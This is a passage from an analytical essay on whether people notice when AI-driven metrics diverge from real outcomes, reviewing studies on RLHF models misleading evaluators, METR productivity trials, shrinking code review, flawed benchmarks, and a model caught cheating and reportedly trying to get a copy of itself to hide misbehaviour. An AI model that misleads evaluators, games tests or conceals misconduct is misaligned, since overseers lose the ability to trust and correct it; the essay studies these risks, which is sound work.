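This changes the understanding step more than the Production Web does. Christiano thought the crucial facts would be too complicated for people to grasp, whereas here they are simple enough to grasp but people reject them. Individuals can still judge outcomes, but they don't reach a shared recognition of what is happening. Better tools for explaining AI would help little, because the people who most need the explanations would choose not to use them.

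The author also suggested why leaders might fail to cooperate even after they understood the danger. A country's AI would have to inspect a rival's AI to be sure that it would keep a promise. Each side would refuse inspection unless it already trusted the other's system not to pass on its secrets.

The author concluded that the story was coherent but unlikely. AI systems have to be truthful where people can check them, and this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees at AI companies would also want honest advice for themselves. The author guessed that, if AI were aligned, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

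### Whether societies would stay passive

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity*, published in August 2026, challenges gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of human influence but neglect feedback that would slow it, as people interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have since gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička thinks opposition could be stronger this time because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better at organizing.

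Jedlička adds that people may react to what they expect from AI before it arrives. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological one. This usefully corrects stories in which resistance begins only once machines are in control. If people strike or vote for strict laws while the economy still needs their work, they may keep the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which would let people compare the results.

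Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than his argument, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do address revolt, arguing that an AI-enhanced security service could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government. But Jedlička is right that they say little about the conflict that might come before that.

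He also observes that when companies lay off workers, protest depends less on the actual cause than on whom the public blames. People can therefore start resisting without understanding much about the cause, but they can also target the wrong thing. An angry public might force a government to ban AI in offices while leaving AI in charge of the police. The reform movements in Part I are misdirected in much the same way.

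## Evidence on whether people notice when measured success and real results differ

The "going out with a whimper" story depends on people missing a decline in real results because the measures look good. Nobody can test this on a whole society, but researchers have tested parts of it on people who judge AI output or work with it. Most of the evidence comes from software, where somebody can often find out later whether the work was good.

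### Evaluators who accepted wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They cited Christiano's 2019 post for the worry that people might believe they are in control when they aren't.

Wen and colleagues began with two small language models that had learned by imitating human work. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers then trained both models by trial and error on an automatic score that stood in for human approval. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

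They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the readers or students knew whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Task and training score | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
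| Reading, score learned from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, score learned from general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at either task. The readers in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than picking between the two answers at random.

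The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain this result. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests students tended to write. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the experiment, which suggests that they missed problems systematically, as Wentworth feared. Taken at face value, these results show that training the models made people worse at judging outcomes, and they favour the story over the detection objection.

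However, the results may not be sound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They admit that their evidence isn't comprehensive, but they don't think the original paper reveals much about what standard training does. The programming experiment has a weakness even without the bugs, because Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and it isn't surprising that the model learned to pass them.

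The table is therefore poor evidence about ordinary AI products. The dispute is also a small example of people detecting a problem. Outsiders could find the bugs because Wen and colleagues had published their code, but the critique came out in December 2025, about 15 months after the paper.

Later work supports the narrower claim that ratings can rise while honesty falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one of its benchmarks, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. These figures don't measure how many people the model fooled.

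Fake citations show how people can miss a problem that they could easily understand. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that only checking reveals whether an answer that looks sourced really is. Any careful reader could look up the reference, but the ratings that developers collect for training are usually made without this expensive step. Such cases support the detection objection more than the story, because people are able to recognise the problem and could choose to pay for the checks.

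### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge what AI does for their own work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial on this in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

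For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results amount to this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| What economists predicted | 61 |
| What machine learning experts predicted | 62 |
| What the programmers predicted | 76 |
| What the programmers believed afterwards | 80 |
| What the trial measured | 119 |

The measured times came from the programmers' own reports on each task, so they knew roughly how long they had worked. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, just as Christiano's voter can't look up what wages would have been under the other candidate. The trial therefore tests causal understanding more than the ability to judge finished work.

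The programmers' mistake supports the story, since even experts with a direct interest in the answer thought they were faster when they were slower. But METR discovered the mistake using only random assignment by coin flip, recorded times and 16 programmers, which supports the detection objection. Becker and colleagues warn that their result depends on the setting, in which programmers worked on large, mature projects they already knew very well. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower.

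METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers were now 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new ones 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals included no effect. METR thought that AI was probably speeding people up by then, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

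The main reason was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for three and make no difference to the other seven. If she submits only those seven, the trial will show no benefit, although AI would save her 15% of her time overall. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

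The missing data probably hid a benefit in this case, but it could hide harm in the same way, because measuring AI's effect requires a comparison with people who still work without it. Clarke worried that dependency would stop people from going back to working without AI. METR's second trial suggests that dependency can also stop them from finding out whether they should, long before anyone is unable to manage without AI.

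METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and they thought it made them three times as fast. METR could look at public work by two of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

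METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that the staff knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates for it. If so, people can learn to distrust a misleading impression once someone has measured it. But the staff may instead have corrected too much or had different work to do. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey.

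### A company that doubled its output

A company can count what its programmers produce instead of relying on their impressions of their own speed. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. His proxy for productivity was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product.

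*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers who had taken up AI with their colleagues in the same months, is a 1.46-fold increase.

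A public target like this invites manipulation, as CompStat did in New York, so He and colleagues looked for it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so developers don't seem to have padded the count with routine maintenance. Output rose when each developer started using AI, not when the officer announced the target, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These findings are evidence against the simplest form of the story, in which people raise a number without doing more work, but they don't show that the added code was valuable.

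The change that the target missed was in who checks the code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the number of pull requests gives a rough picture of one developer's month:

| Pull requests per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
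| All | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 8 | 9 |
| Approved or discussed by a person in some way | 19 | 30 |
| With no human review | 2 | 14 |

People therefore gave about as many written reviews as before, but roughly six times as many changes went through without human review. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. This is close to the point in Part I where people hand the checking to AI systems as well. The company itself decided to send changes through automated review and approval, so it knew this was happening.

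The available signs of quality stayed roughly steady. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If the lighter review had let through many changes that broke the product, developers would have had to undo more of them.

However, developers undo a change only after somebody has noticed the fault, so the revert rate can leave out faults, much as police reports can leave out burglaries. The flat revert rate is good evidence against faults that customers would quickly run into, but weak evidence about security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. He and colleagues similarly conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

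*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports less reassuring telemetry from the vendor Faros AI. In a panel of 22,000 developers, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the developers' gains from AI. Somebody had to detect these bugs to count them, but that evidently didn't keep the faults out of the product.

Studies of public code give a mixed picture of how closely people look:

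- Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.
- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI without any explicit review.
- In a study of 224 organizations that develop AI, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed AI pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come from a few very active contributors.
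- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code.

These findings are compatible, because people may look harder at the AI code they review while leaving more of it unread. The findings are mainly about how well people understand the system. A company whose engineers have read less and less of its code may still see that its product works, but will find it harder to repair when it breaks.

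### More code and few more users

He and colleagues followed the code until shortly after developers had merged it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed it further, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't and compared their later output. With the newest tools, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases (versions made available to users) by only 30%.

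A manager who judged AI by commits would have seen six times the improvement that appeared in releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match the new releases.

Releases did go up, so this isn't Goodhart's law in its harmful form. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the work people still have to do, such as deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means neither is a good replacement for the other. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity and equal weight on both, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

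The study tests outcome judgement, and it supports the detection objection in one respect. For each measure that made AI look good, researchers could also count something closer to what people want. A software company can do the same with its own releases and customers, but the study doesn't show whether companies did this or kept rewarding commits. Downloads are also still a proxy, since an app may gain users because it is addictive. Total usage may have stayed flat only because people have no more hours to spend on their phones.

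### Experts who caught a failing measure

In two cases from 2026, the people who relied on a measure discovered for themselves that it had stopped working. The first involves SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of AI coding. It contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

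At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the problem description. If all 82 were impossible to pass and the benchmark's other 418 problems were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models would already have been close to it.

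The second fault inflated scores. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or solutions, so it must have seen them in training. One clue was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

This case favours the detection objection. The engineers had all three kinds of understanding, since they could recognize a correct solution, explain why a test rejected it and say what a better benchmark would need. Epoch AI, a research institute outside the company that runs its own evaluations, now also labels the benchmark as flawed.

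However, OpenAI chose problems for the audit that a model often failed, so the audit was likely to find tests that reject good work but likely to miss tests that accept bad work. Part I depends on the second kind of error, in which the score is high and the result is poor. When a solution passes, people have no reason to check it unless it looks suspicious, as those 31 solutions did.

The replacement also didn't last long. OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test for flaws as well. So far, people have been able to keep replacing the measure. Whether 18 months is quick enough depends on how fast events move, and Christiano once suggested that only about a year might pass between things going wrong and an AI takeover.

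The second case is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) caught this model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

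| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Automatic scoring without a check for cheating would have made the model seem more than 20 times as capable as the usual method did. METR noticed this, which is an example of outcome judgement working well. But knowing that the measure had failed didn't give METR a better one, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors.

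METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But it saw the same difficulty that Karnofsky illustrated with Lance Armstrong, and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR said external testing before release cannot settle the question. It had agreed to let OpenAI review its report before publication, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

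### From single firms to a whole society

All of these studies may make detection look easier than it is, because researchers can show that a measure and a result differ only if they have another way to find out the result. Wen and colleagues had answers that people had worked out without a time limit, METR had a comparison with work done without AI, and Demirer and colleagues had release counts. The evidence therefore comes entirely from settings where at least a few people could still judge outcomes, while Part I is about what happens when those settings become rare.

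The studies also leave out most of the obstacles to correction described in Part I. No AI system lobbied to keep SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI lost little by giving it up. The programmers who misjudged their speed had no reason to hide the truth once METR measured it. A police force or finance ministry that discovered a similar error would have to admit it in public, and people who benefited from the old figures would dispute the new ones.

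Size also matters, and could help or hurt. A country has far more people looking for problems than one software company does, including rivals, journalists and customers with different blind spots. But a society in which AI does most of the work everywhere couldn't hire outsiders who still understand such systems, as a company that loses track of its code can.
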